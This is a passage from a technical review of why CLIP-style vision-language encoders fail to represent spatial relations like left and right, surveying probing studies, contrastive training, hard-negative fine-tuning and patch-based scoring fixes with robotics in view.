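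Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also predict the native score's accuracy from the geometry. They treat the embeddings of "left" and "right" photographs as two clouds of the same shape. If $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the difference between the centres of the clouds, $\Sigma$ describes their spread, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference between the two caption embeddings, then

$$
P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}}{2\sqrt{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma\,\boldsymbol{\delta}}}\right)
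$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%. The top of the fraction corresponds to the small gap in the toy calculation. The bottom is the ordinary variation from photograph to photograph along the same direction, which the toy calculation left out. The predictions for left and right were off by 1.6 percentage points on average. With the best possible weights in place of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the formula gives 93.5%, compared with the 50.2% that the captions achieved.

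For these photographs, the image embedding contains enough information to separate left from right. But the caption embeddings are nearly orthogonal to the direction that separates them, so the difference barely affects the image-text score.

### When pooling loses the order

In each pair of furniture photographs, the chair stays in place and the mug moves from one side to the other, which changes which parts of the picture are occupied. An embedding could therefore encode that something small is on the left without encoding that it is a mug.

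A second experiment by Mostajabdaveh and Zhou removes this clue. They cut two objects out of photographs, pasted them on a plain background, and rotated the arrangement in 90-degree steps while keeping each object upright. Each of the 300 sets has four pictures, with object A to the right of B, then below it, to its left and above it. Between the first and third pictures, the only difference is that the two objects have swapped places.

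Recovering the arrangement of objects from an image embedding requires identifying the axis along which they lie (horizontal or vertical) and their order along it. A linear probe identified the axis in 99.8% to 100% of cases. Its accuracy on the order was near chance for nine of the ten encoders and ranged from 46% to 59% across all ten. The exception, RN50-CLIP, reached 63% on a subset of the pictures. Three kinds of nonlinear classifier did little better. To check that these classifiers were sensitive enough, the researchers added an artificial signal of the same strength to the embeddings, and all three recovered it at least 97.8% of the time.

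An untrained formula that uses the patch features and the names of the two objects distinguished the four arrangements with 81% to 99% accuracy. Guessing gives 25%, and knowing the axis but guessing the order gives 50%. The patch features therefore contain the information about arrangement, but when the encoder pools them, that information is either lost or changed into a form these classifiers can't use.

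"Lost" may be slightly too strong. The probes had to work on pairs of objects they had not been trained on, and "A" is a cat in one set and a chair in the next. They would also fail if the embedding recorded the order differently for every pair, much as CLIP's colour binding differs between combinations. The experiment shows that the pooled embedding has no general record of which object is where, but a probe trained only on one particular block and bowl might still succeed.

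A robot's camera frames are closer to the furniture photographs in one respect, because the bowl usually stays still while the block moves, which changes the parts of the image that are occupied. The image embedding may well separate success from failure here, even though comparing it with the goal sentence doesn't reveal the difference. If the robot had to swap the two objects, the frames before and after would be more like the pasted pictures, and the pooled embedding might differ little between them.

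### Cluttered scenes

In cluttered everyday scenes, unlike in clean photographs, the pooled embedding lacks most of the usable information about left and right, at least in any form a linear probe can read. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou repeated the probing on 1,224 left-right questions from VSR, a benchmark built on ordinary photographs. Probes on the image embedding scored between 48% and 53%, no better than a method that saw only the text. When the researchers kept only common pairs of object types, to make the test more like the one on furniture, the probes still scored no more than 54%, while the formula for the patch features reached 72% to 75%.

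Several factors probably make spatial relations harder to recover from the embedding of a crowded scene. A furniture photograph has one relation worth recording, and the overall balance of the picture is enough to identify it, because a mug on the left makes the left side fuller. In a street scene with a person, two cars and a dog, the overall balance is almost no help in determining whether the dog is left of the person. Each object also contributes less to the pooled embedding as the number of objects grows.

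The question is also different. With the furniture, the sentence always describes where the small object is relative to the large one, so the picture alone determines whether "left" is correct. In a street scene, the answer also depends on which two objects the sentence names and in which order. The probe applies a fixed set of weights to the image embedding, so it gives one answer per picture regardless of the names. The formula for the patch features takes the names into account, which would give it an advantage over the probe even if the two representations contained the same information.

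A table with a block, a bowl, some tools and a robot arm falls between these cases. The camera and most of the objects stay the same, which should help a probe trained for that table. But a probe that estimates the block's position from the left-right balance of the picture would also change its estimate when the arm moves from one side to the other.

### What the text encoder keeps

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, measured how much information about a spatial relation remains in the end-of-sentence vector that the text encoder keeps, mainly in CLIP ViT-B/32. They took photograph descriptions of up to five short sentences and changed one colour ("red" to "blue") or one relation ("on" to "beneath") at a time. They trained a linear probe to identify the colour or relation from the original descriptions, then checked whether it identified the new one after the change.

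For comparison, they ran the same probe on plain word counts, which record that "beneath" occurs in the text but not what role it plays. The table shows how many percentage points above guessing each probe scored.

| Changed detail | Word counts | CLIP's text embedding | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 33.2 | 31.2 | 94% |
| Spatial relation | 37.2 | 7.0 | 19% |

Changing a relation also moved the text embedding much less than changing a colour did. The cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after the change was 0.992 for relations and 0.943 for colours. SigLIP's text embedding moved about twice as far as CLIP's when the relation changed, but its probe did no better, at 3.8 points above guessing. A larger movement doesn't help the probe if its direction varies between sentences.

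Some of the loss comes from encoding five sentences as one vector. When the description contained only the sentence with the changed detail, the share kept rose to 52% for relations and 98% for colours. The 52% is the more relevant figure for a goal like "the block is left of the bowl", and the rise is a reason not to add a long description of the scene to the relation.

The relation is still easy to find inside the text encoder before pooling. A probe on the vectors at the relation word scored 93.0 points above guessing, out of a possible 93.8. As Garg and Shani note, this shows only that the vector at "beneath" still identifies the word "beneath". Averaging the vectors of all the words instead of using the end-of-sentence vector raised the relation score only from 7.0 to 9.3 points, so a simple average would not solve the problem.

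Recording the relation word is also not enough to represent "block left of bowl", because "bowl left of block" contains the same word. Garg and Shani therefore trained a probe to tell 1,280 short captions from versions with the two nouns swapped. It was right 57.4% of the time, where word counts give exactly 50%. They describe even this weak result as an upper limit on how well the embedding records noun order, because the original caption is usually more plausible ("cup on table" rather than "table on cup") and the probe may have used that difference.

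The result can also be too low. Nothing about "the block is left of the bowl" marks it as the original and "the bowl is left of the block" as the swapped version, so the probe would do no better than chance on such a pair even if the text encoder recorded the order perfectly. The near-perfect text probes for colours had a better-defined task, which was to identify the colour of a named shape. A comparable test for relations would be to identify which of two named objects is on the left, but Garg and Shani did not run one.

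Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested whether earlier layers of the text encoder give a better caption vector. At every layer, they took the vector at the position the encoder normally pools from and compared it with the image embeddings of the pasted pictures. Across 147 layers in eight encoders, the caption vector matched the right arrangement out of four between 23% and 31% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. No layer they examined contained a left-right direction that matches the images, so the text encoders don't seem to build one and then discard it near the end.

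## What contrastive training rewards, and what retraining changes

Contrastive training does little to reward an encoder for learning a left-right direction that images and text share. Suppose one of the 32,768 pairs in a CLIP batch is a photograph captioned "a block to the left of a bowl", and the other captions are about weddings, shoes, sunsets and so on. An encoder that registers only "block" and "bowl" will pick the right caption unless another caption in the batch mentions both objects.

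### What it costs to ignore a relation

Kamath and colleagues made this argument about prepositions. A batch of that size may well contain several breeds of dog, so the encoder has to learn what a Bernese mountain dog looks like. But the batch is unlikely to contain two captions that differ only in a preposition.

The loss formula shows how little is at stake. An encoder that guessed among all 32,768 captions would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768\approx10.4$ per image. One that recognised every object but ignored how they were arranged would have a loss near zero, except where the batch also contained the opposite caption. It would then give each of the two captions half the probability, for a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. By one estimate, about 0.1% of web captions describe a visible spatial relation. Even if every one of them had its opposite in the same batch, ignoring relations would raise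 the average loss by only

$$
0.001\times0.69\approx0.0007
$$

Most of these captions will have no opposite in the batch, so the real penalty is smaller still.

Counts and states work the same way. The encoder needs the number in "three cups on a shelf" only if the batch also contains two or four cups on a shelf, and it needs "open" in "an open drawer" only if the batch also contains a similar picture of a closed drawer. Colours probably matter more often. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* reports that the word "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, the public collection of about two billion image-text pairs used to train OpenCLIP. At that rate, a batch of 32,768 would include about 1,000 captions with the word. If some of them describe black shoes, the batch may well contain white shoes too.

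Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP further on 4 million LAION pairs whose captions contain spatial prepositions, in batches of 2,048. The loss fell to about 0.01, which means the model gave the right caption a probability of about 99%. Yet accuracy on What'sUp, where guessing gives 25%, rose only from 31.0% to 33.1%. The encoder had almost solved the training task without learning to distinguish the prepositions.

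### Retrieval with scrambled captions

Finding the right caption in a batch is a small version of image-text retrieval, the task of matching pictures with captions in a large collection. If retrieval doesn't require word order, the training loss probably doesn't either. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with the shuffled captions described earlier. The table shows the percentage of the 5,000 photographs for which each model ranked a correct caption first.

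| Captions | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3 | 81.4 | 79.1 | 45.4 |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0 | 71.0 | 65.5 | 33.5 |
| All words shuffled | 34.1 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 33.8 |

CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers, which is more than the "marginal" loss Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe. Still, it kept more than four-fifths of its accuracy when nouns and adjectives were shuffled, which destroys the information about which object is where. Some of the drop may also come from the odd wording rather than the missing information, because scrambled sentences look unlike most training captions. The researchers also cut the images into four rows, four columns or nine rectangles and rearranged the pieces, and most models again lost little accuracy.

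These experiments test encoders that are already trained, so they show only indirectly what training requires. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite more direct evidence from 2021, when another group trained contrastive models on unordered sets of words instead of captions. These models were not significantly worse than caption-trained ones at recognising what a picture shows.

### What captions leave out

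Captions rarely describe spatial relations. Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of LAION-2B captions, after removing phrases such as "under $25". The word "background" alone appeared in 0.84%, which fits their finding that CLIP models judged depth better when a caption used that word.

Many of the spatial words in captions teach the encoder nothing about the image. One caption mentions a bus "coming up right behind you", but it only transcribes text printed on the image, which shows no bus. "Left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the photograph. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, published in February 2026, therefore checked samples of 100 captions by hand. A keyword search found spatial terms in 0.3% of LAION captions, but only about a third of these described a relation visible in the image, or an estimated 0.1% of all captions. Number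 words appeared in 8.8% of captions, and an estimated 1.7% of captions gave a visible count. The study did not measure how often captions mention states such as "open" or "half full".

The paper calls this pattern reporting bias, meaning that people systematically leave out certain things they can see. It explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims. Grice argued that speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" suggests that the position matters. Writing "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six of them, and few readers care about the exact number. When people do mention a relation, they tend to start with the smaller or more movable object, so "a poster above a bed" is more common than "a bed under a poster". The training data therefore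 contains few of the reversed captions that would force an encoder to attend to noun order.

People can supply these details when asked. The researchers had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions for COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, 8 captions described a spatial relation and 23 gave a count. The instructions for PixMo, a newer dataset, asked for positions and counts, and under them 21 captions described a spatial relation and 43 gave a count.

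More data of the same kind would leave the bias in place. In tests of 32 OpenCLIP models of five sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion distinct image-text pairs, spatial accuracy did not improve with more computation. It was 30.6% for the smallest model size and 28.4% for the largest, where guessing gives 25%. Counting accuracy did improve, from 43.4% for the smallest size to 59.0% for the largest, but the trend implied that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. That estimate may be optimistic, since the counting images came from LAION, the models' own training data.

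The researchers also tested a model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It did worse than the English-only model on spatial relations (27.4% against 30.6%) and much worse on counting (23.3% against 43.4%). They conclude that speakers of all languages leave out the same details. One comparison between two models is weak evidence for this, and the counting test favours the English-only model, which had probably seen many of the test images with their original captions.

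Reporting bias makes relations rare, but 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million. Reporting bias also cannot explain why further training on 4 million captions with prepositions helped so little. Some of those captions were ambiguous or irrelevant, but the encoder could also usually match images to captions in a batch without using the preposition.

### Adding wrong captions to the batch

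If ordinary batches make the task too easy, the obvious remedy is to add wrong captions that name the same objects. This is how Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP. For each caption in COCO, a program swapped two nouns, adjectives, verbs or longer phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" became "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". They then trained CLIP further with these hard negatives in the batch, so the loss for choosing a caption for image $i$ became

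$$
-\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}+\sum_j e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}'_j}}
$$

where $\mathbf{y}'_j$ is the embedding of the swapped version of caption $j$. An encoder that ignores word order can no longer get the loss close to zero, because it cannot separate $\mathbf{y}_i$ from $\mathbf{y}'_i$.

NegCLIP's training batches also included similar photographs, each drawn at random from the three closest, by CLIP similarity, to an image already in the batch. But these photographs rarely show the opposite arrangement. No image matches a swapped caption either, so the part of the loss that trains the model to pick the right image for a caption leaves swapped captions out. NegCLIP is therefore trained to choose between captions that describe different arrangements, but a robot with a fixed goal sentence has to tell which image shows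 the right one.

Later methods mainly changed how the wrong captions are made, according to *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025). SVLC replaces words using a lookup table or a language model. DAC first has other models write better, more detailed captions, then alters those. TripletCLIP has a language model change an object, attribute or relation, then has an image generator draw a picture to match the wrong caption, so the encoder trains on opposing pictures as well as opposing captions. However, Kamath and colleagues note that image generators also struggle with spatial relations, so a picture for "the bowl is left of the block" may show the wrong arrangement.

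NegCLIP did much better than CLIP on its makers' own tests. Accuracy at choosing the original COCO caption over four scrambled versions rose from 46% to 86%. On ARO's relation test, NegCLIP averaged 80% across all relations, compared with 59% for CLIP and 64% for a version trained on COCO without the wrong captions. It still classified images about as well as CLIP.

NegCLIP averaged 80%, but it stayed at 50% on left and right. Its largest gains came on relations where one order of the nouns is absurd. On "wearing", it rose from 47% to 99%, and it can reject "the shirt is wearing the man" from the text alone. Further training without any wrong captions had already raised that score to 88%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning which sentences are plausible.

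### Do the gains carry over?

NegCLIP scored 34.4% and CLIP 31.0% on What'sUp, which includes photographs of unusual arrangements. In their review of earlier work, Gandhi and colleagues call the gains from this and similar training modest and inconsistent.

One reason is that an encoder can learn to penalise any changed caption, even if the meaning is the same. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) tests this by adding a third caption, a correct rewording of the original. In the paper's published examples, DAC scores the original caption above the wrong one, but scores the correct rewording below both. CLIP had ranked some of these examples correctly before the extra training. A version trained on correct rewordings as well as wrong captions got the examples right.

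For a robot, this could mean that "the bowl is on the right of the block" scores lower than a false sentence that resembles the original caption. In the same examples, DAC also gave lower scores than CLIP to all three captions, including the original. Anyone who replaces CLIP with a retrained version would therefore have to reset any success threshold.

Kamath and colleagues tried to teach prepositions directly in two further runs. In the first, they trained CLIP on 300,000 examples of spatial relations from two existing photo collections. On new photographs from those collections, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 63.9% for one collection and from 46.9% to 59.5% for the other. On What'sUp, it fell from 31.0% to 26.7%. The encoder had learned something about relations in the collections' photographs that did not help with the What'sUp images.

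They then returned to the 4 million LAION pairs and added a wrong caption to each, with the preposition replaced by its opposite. After this training, What'sUp accuracy was 29.3%. The training loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the wrong captions. They report that the right and wrong captions had similar losses, and suggest that CLIP had narrowed the choice to those two but couldn't learn which was right. That explanation doesn't fit the size of the loss well. An encoder that split its probability evenly between the two captions would have a loss of about 0.69, while a loss of 5.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.7% for the right caption. Either the encoder often gave a wrong caption high probability, or the training failed more generally. The run is therefore poor evidence that CLIP cannot learn prepositions, although larger models and more data produced the same pattern.

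The counting loss described earlier used similar wrong captions and worked much better. A count may be easier to learn because it does not depend on which object the sentence names first.

### When every caption states a relation

These experiments all started from an encoder that had already learned to ignore most relations. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead trained 24 CLIP-type models from scratch on 373,528 annotated photographs, with three models in each of eight conditions. They varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation, from none to all. In the last condition, every caption contained a randomly chosen relation word, so the captions could not teach what the word meant.

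They tested the models on What'sUp by comparing two photographs against the same caption and counting how often the correct one scored higher. Guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the cosine similarity between the text embeddings for "left" and "right".

| Captions stating a relation | Correct photograph scored higher (%) | Cosine of "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 0.998 |
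| 1% | 49.4 | 0.794 |
| 5% | 50.8 | 0.973 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 0.956 |
| 25% | 50.2 | 0.983 |
| 50% | 48.1 | 0.984 |
| All | 49.7 | 0.987 |
| All, relation chosen at random | 51.0 | 0.948 |

The models trained on true relations did no better than those trained on random ones. In further runs, varying the wording across 2,100 sentence patterns, including "on the left, A; on the right, B" and "A is west of B", raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Rare mentions of relations therefore cannot fully explain the failure, at least in models of this size.

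Mostajabdaveh and Zhou emphasise the cosine of 0.987 between the embeddings of "left" and "right". The two words appear in nearly identical contexts, and the loss does not require the model to separate them, so their embeddings stay close. But the 1% row shows that moving them apart is not enough. Its cosine of 0.794 puts the embeddings about four times as far apart as at 0.987, and those models still scored 49.4%. The left-right direction in the text embeddings still did not line up with the one in the image embeddings. The cosine between the two directions never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and its sign varied between training runs.

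Linear probes on the image embeddings were 75% correct when all captions stated a relation, compared with 66–73% when none did. The captions may have improved the left-right information in the image embeddings, but the native score still did not reflect it.

### Putting the opposite picture in the same batch

Even when every caption states a relation, a batch may contain few opposites, so the encoder can still match images to captions by recognizing objects. In a second experiment, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou removed this shortcut by mirroring each photograph, exchanging "left" and "right" in its caption, and putting both versions in the same batch of 1,024. They trained comparison models on the same pairs but kept the two versions in different batches. They decided beforehand that a score of 70% or more would confirm that the encoder had needed opposites in the same batch, and that 55% or less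 would count as no effect.

The three models trained with opposites in the batch scored 47.1%, 48.5% and 52.9%, while the three trained without them scored 39.8%, 41.7% and 48.5%. Under the study's rule, this difference does not count as an effect.

The result is evidence against a simple version of the batch argument, that adding the opposite examples would be enough to fix the problem. But the models saw only 65,536 examples ten times each, or about 655,000 in total, while the smallest OpenCLIP runs in the scaling study saw 3 billion. The researchers answer that a probe could read left and right from the image embeddings about as well as in their larger training runs, so the models had learned something about position. That does not show that the models could recognise the objects. With these models, the formula that reads an arrangement from patch features and object names identified the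 correct one of four arrangements in only 32–37% of cases, compared with 81–99% with public encoders. A model that cannot reliably find the mug has little chance of learning that the mug is on the left, even when the batch includes the opposite example.

Their fine-tuning experiments avoid this weakness, because they start from a fully trained OpenCLIP model. That model ranked the correct What'sUp photograph higher in 50.5% of cases. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained it on 256,000 pairs in three different ways:

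- Adjusting a small set of added weights gave 51.5%.
- Hard negatives in the style of NegCLIP gave 49.5%.
- Computer-drawn scenes with their left-right opposites in the batch gave 48.5%.

One photograph pair changes the score by about half a point, so none of these differences means much. The third run is the most relevant to robotics because its pictures came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robots. Its training loss fell to 0.013, so the model learned to match the simulated pictures with their captions almost perfectly, but this did not transfer to photographs. Each run lasted only 2,000 steps, and Mostajabdaveh and Zhou do not claim that longer training would also fail.

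### Studies that did teach left and right

Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (*What's left can't be right*, 2023) trained CLIP further on synthetic pictures assembled from separate objects, with each picture's left-right opposite in the same batch. They report that such data can teach CLIP to tell left from right, and that the result generalises well to natural images. According to Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, accuracy on the left and right cases in the ARO benchmark rose from 49% to 56–57%.

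With thousands of test cases, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. An encoder that reliably picked the right caption in 13% of cases and chose at random in the rest would score 56.5%. The encoder also has to choose between two captions for one photograph. If the bonus $d$ for a correct match is small, it may be enough to decide between two equally plausible captions but still be smaller than the difference in $a$ between two photographs. The improvement could then disappear in the test that resembles a robot's task.

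The table compares the designs.

| Experiment | Starting model | Training pictures | Opposites in the batch | Choice in the test | Left/right accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoehing and colleagues, 2023 | Pretrained CLIP | Assembled from objects | Yes | Two captions | 49 before, 56–57 after |
| Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, all captions relational | None | Photographs | Only by chance | Two photographs | 50 |
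| Same researchers, mirrored pairs | None | Photographs and their mirror images | Yes | Two photographs | 50, against 43 without opposites |
| Same researchers, simulated scenes | Pretrained OpenCLIP | MuJoCo renders | Yes | Two photographs | 50.5 before, 48.5 after |

The study in the last row comes closest to repeating the 2023 experiment, but it used different pictures and a somewhat different training recipe because the original data were not publicly available, so it is not a failed replication. Finding out whether the disagreement comes from the training or the test would require running both tests on the same retrained model.

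A clearer success comes from a much simpler setting. *Left–Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained small image and text encoders from scratch on artificial scenes of one or two objects arranged along a line. The encoders learned left and right, even for pairs of objects they had not seen together. A greater variety of labels helped more with new pairs than a greater variety of layouts. The paper also traced part of the mechanism to the attention layers, where combining an object's identity with its position produced a gradient from left to right. Removing that contribution made the encoders much worse at telling left from right.

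A contrastive loss can therefore teach the relation under favourable conditions. A small artificial world may provide them simply because it has few objects. If it had 20 kinds of object, for example, there would be only 380 ordered pairs, so a batch of 1,000 two-object scenes would usually contain both "A left of B" and "B left of A". The encoder would then constantly need the relation to lower its loss. A single robot workspace also has few objects, and its camera can record a block and a bowl in both arrangements, so training on such pairs might work better there than it has on web photographs. None of these experiments tested this.

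## Reading relations from image patches

The score can be repaired without retraining the encoder, because the embeddings or patch features often already encode how the objects are arranged. Three groups kept the encoder frozen and changed how they computed the score from its output. The first still used the pooled image embedding, and the other two used the patch features. Another option, covered with the manipulation experiments, is to train a reward model on automatically generated spatial captions.

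### A linear map on the text embedding

Koishigarina and colleagues insert a matrix $A$ between the two embeddings:

$$
s=\mathbf{x}\cdot A\mathbf{y}
$$

The new score is computed from the ordinary image embedding $\mathbf{x}$ and caption embedding $\mathbf{y}$. Training starts with $A$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the original score unchanged, and adds swapped captions to the batch, as in NegCLIP. For the smaller CLIP model, $A$ has about 262,000 entries, compared with 151 million parameters in the encoders. With one goal sentence, a robot computes $A\mathbf{y}_{\text{goal}}$ only once, so scoring each frame's embedding still takes a single dot product.

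The table shows the percentage accuracy at choosing the right caption over a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The first three rows use computer-drawn scenes held out from training. The last column shows results for CLIP with all its parameters retrained; for the photographs, this model is NegCLIP.

| Test | CLIP | With linear map | Retrained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 95 | 100 |
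| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 97 | 100 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| ARO, attributes | 63 | 69 | 71 |
| ARO, relations | 63 | 82 | 81 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62 | 74 | 75 |

The results on drawn scenes are stronger evidence than the gain on ARO's relations. "Red cube and blue sphere" is as plausible as "blue cube and red sphere", so the map must be using the picture to choose between them. At least for two objects, this contradicts Kang and colleagues' argument that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot fix binding. On ARO's relations, a model can get many of the answers right from the wording alone. When Koishigarina and colleagues left the swapped captions out of training, the map scored 59% there, below plain CLIP.

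The map also needs training examples of each colour on each shape. It was right only 1.3% of the time on a version of the drawn scenes that left some pairs, such as a brown cube, out of training. This is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the map was biased towards the pairs in its training data. The map also made general recognition worse. ImageNet accuracy fell from 56% to 46% after training on COCO captions, and to 51% after training on a larger web collection.

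Learning colours did not improve the map's accuracy on positions. It scored 31% on What'sUp, the same as CLIP, where guessing gives 25%. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on half of the data from three spatial benchmarks and tested it on the other half, it reached 54% on What'sUp. This improvement may not carry over to photographs of another table, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection.

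Mostajabdaveh and Zhou ran into that problem when they tried to build a left-right map by geometry alone. They rotated the text directions for "left", "right", "above" and "below" onto the matching image directions, estimated from their pasted pictures of two objects. None of the 13 encoders they tried reached their threshold of 70% on left and right in What'sUp. The directions from the pasted pictures were almost at right angles to those that separate the What'sUp photographs. Pooling had mostly lost the order of the objects in the pasted pictures, which made them poorly suited to estimating a general direction. A map fitted to photographs of the robot's own table might do better, but only if the image embedding still contains the arrangement of the objects.

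### Comparing every word with every patch

Kang and colleagues avoid pooling altogether. Their version of CLIP divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and adds one vector for the whole picture, which gives 197 image vectors. For the text, they keep the vectors for up to 30 word pieces instead of only the end-of-sentence vector. They compute the cosine of every word-piece vector with every image vector and arrange the results in a grid of 30 rows and 197 columns, which they call a dense cosine similarity map. For "the block is left of the bowl", one row shows how well each patch matches "block" and another how well it matches "bowl".

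The row for "left" is of little use because no patch shows a "left". Kang and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed row of random numbers that labels the relation, with a different row for "right of". A small convolutional network then reads the grid and produces a single score. It receives only the grid, not the picture or the words, so it has to learn a pattern, such as giving "left of" a high score when the first object's row stands out in the left-hand columns and the second object's in the right-hand ones.

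Kang and colleagues found that an object's name was often less similar to the patches showing the object than to the rest of the picture. The network can learn to use a similarity grid with this inverted pattern, but a program that simply looked for the best-matching patch would often pick the wrong one.

They trained one network on computer-drawn scenes and another on COCO photographs, with around 20,000 examples each. Every example came with a caption with the relation reversed and a picture with the two objects swapped. For COCO, they made this picture by exchanging the contents of the two objects' bounding boxes. Scores in the table are percentages, and CLIP refers to the ViT-B/16 model that supplies the grids.

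| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP | Grid, trained on drawn scenes | Grid, trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp | 25.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Positions in COCO photographs | 50.0 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 65.6 | 72.4 |
| Positions in Visual Genome photographs | 50.0 | 51.5 | 47.2 | 64.4 | 67.0 |

Accuracy on What'sUp roughly doubled, and the network trained only on drawn scenes did almost as well as the other network. The improvement comes from the patch grid, since the earlier network, which received only the pooled embeddings, had stayed at chance. Still, the better of the two networks picked the wrong preposition for more than a third of the photographs.

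The result was weaker when captions were worded more freely. On two benchmarks with such captions, the network trained on drawn scenes was no better than CLIP. Kang and colleagues then trained new networks, using a language model to find the relation words. These reached 63.5% on one benchmark, where CLIP scored 50.8%, but only 63.8% on the other, where CLIP scored 60.2%. This matters less for robot goals than for a search engine, because robot goals can follow a fixed template. A more serious limitation is that the method treats "in front of" as a synonym of "below", and "behind" as a synonym of "above". Nearer objects do appear lower in the picture when a table is seen at an angle. But on a set of shelves, "the cup is below the box" and "the cup is in front of the box" are different goals, and this score cannot distinguish them.

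In all of these tests, the model chooses among several captions for one photograph. It was also trained to choose between two pictures, as a robot must, but Kang and colleagues do not report a separate result for that task.

### The spatial moment

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also compare words with patches, but their method needs no trained network. It is the untrained formula that recovered the order of the pasted objects from the patch features. The input is an image and a relation split into three parts: object A, the relation, object B. For each object, the method asks how far to the left or right its matching patches lie:

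$$
m(A)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\;\mathbf{p}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}(A)
$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches, $\mathbf{p}_j$ is the feature of patch $j$, and $x_j$ is the patch's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The vector $\mathbf{y}(A)$ is the text embedding for object A, for example of "a photo of a block", so its dot product with $\mathbf{p}_j$ measures how relevant patch $j$ is to the block. Physicists call a sum of positions weighted this way a first moment. The score for "A left of B" is $m(B)-m(A)$, and the score for "A right of B" is $m(A)-m(B)$.

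A strip of four patches is enough to follow the arithmetic. Their positions are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the block is on the far left, so the patches' relevance to "block" is 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Then

$$
m(\text{block})=\tfrac14\left(-0.75\times0.8-0.25\times0.2+0.25\times0.2+0.75\times0.2\right)=-0.1125
$$

The bowl is on the far right. Its relevance values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which give $m(\text{bowl})=+0.1125$. "Block left of bowl" scores $0.1125-(-0.1125)=+0.225$, and "bowl left of block" scores −0.225. The background relevance of 0.2 cancels because the positions are symmetric around zero.

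The word "left" only determines which object's moment is subtracted from the other's. Its text embedding isn't used, so it no longer matters that CLIP's text and image directions for left and right aren't aligned. Above and below work the same way with vertical positions.

The difficult step is getting patch features that can be compared with text. Pushing each patch through CLIP's last layers separately gave a score that was right for only 13.1% of the left-right cases in What'sUp, where guessing gives 50%. A result so far below chance means that the relevance was inverted, much as Kang and colleagues had seen. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead split up what the encoder's own pooling step does. If $\mathbf{h}_j$ is a patch's feature before pooling, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the weighted average that pooling forms, and $g$ the layers after it, they take

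$$
\mathbf{p}_j=g(\boldsymbol{\mu})+J_g(\boldsymbol{\mu})\,(\mathbf{h}_j-\boldsymbol{\mu})
$$

where the matrix $J_g$ describes how the output of $g$ responds to small changes in its input. With the pooling weights, these patch features add up exactly to the original image embedding, so each can be read as one patch's contribution to it. On the same photographs, this raised the accuracy from 13.1% to 77.2%.

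The complete score adds the moment to the native score:

$$
s=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}+\beta\,c\,\left[m(B)-m(A)\right]
$$

The factor $c$ scales the image's summed patch vector to length 1, and $\beta$ balances the two parts so they vary by similar amounts. The four-patch example omits both. Setting $\beta$ requires some ordinary captioned photographs but no relation labels. If the sentence names no relation, the second part is zero, leaving only the native score.

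### Left and right in 118,287 photographs

To test the score, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched 118,287 COCO photographs with 6,595 left-right queries. Each query had one target photograph and up to 20 others that showed the same two kinds of object with left and right swapped. The test scores several pictures against one caption, as a robot does with its camera frames. The table gives the percentage of reversed photographs that the target outscored, and how often the target outscored all of them. MetaCLIP is a CLIP-type model trained on a different selection of web data.

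| Encoder | Left/right, native | Left/right, with moment | Above/below, native | Above/below, with moment | Beats all 20 (left/right), native | Beats all 20 (left/right), with moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.0 | 83.9 | 49.7 | 80.6 | 4.8 | 41.1 |
| MetaCLIP | 51.3 | 80.8 | 50.6 | 78.1 | 4.6 | 36.5 |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 52.0 | 86.2 | 52.0 | 84.0 | 5.1 | 46.8 |
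| SigLIP 2 (base) | 52.2 | 93.8 | 51.2 | 90.2 | 5.1 | 67.5 |
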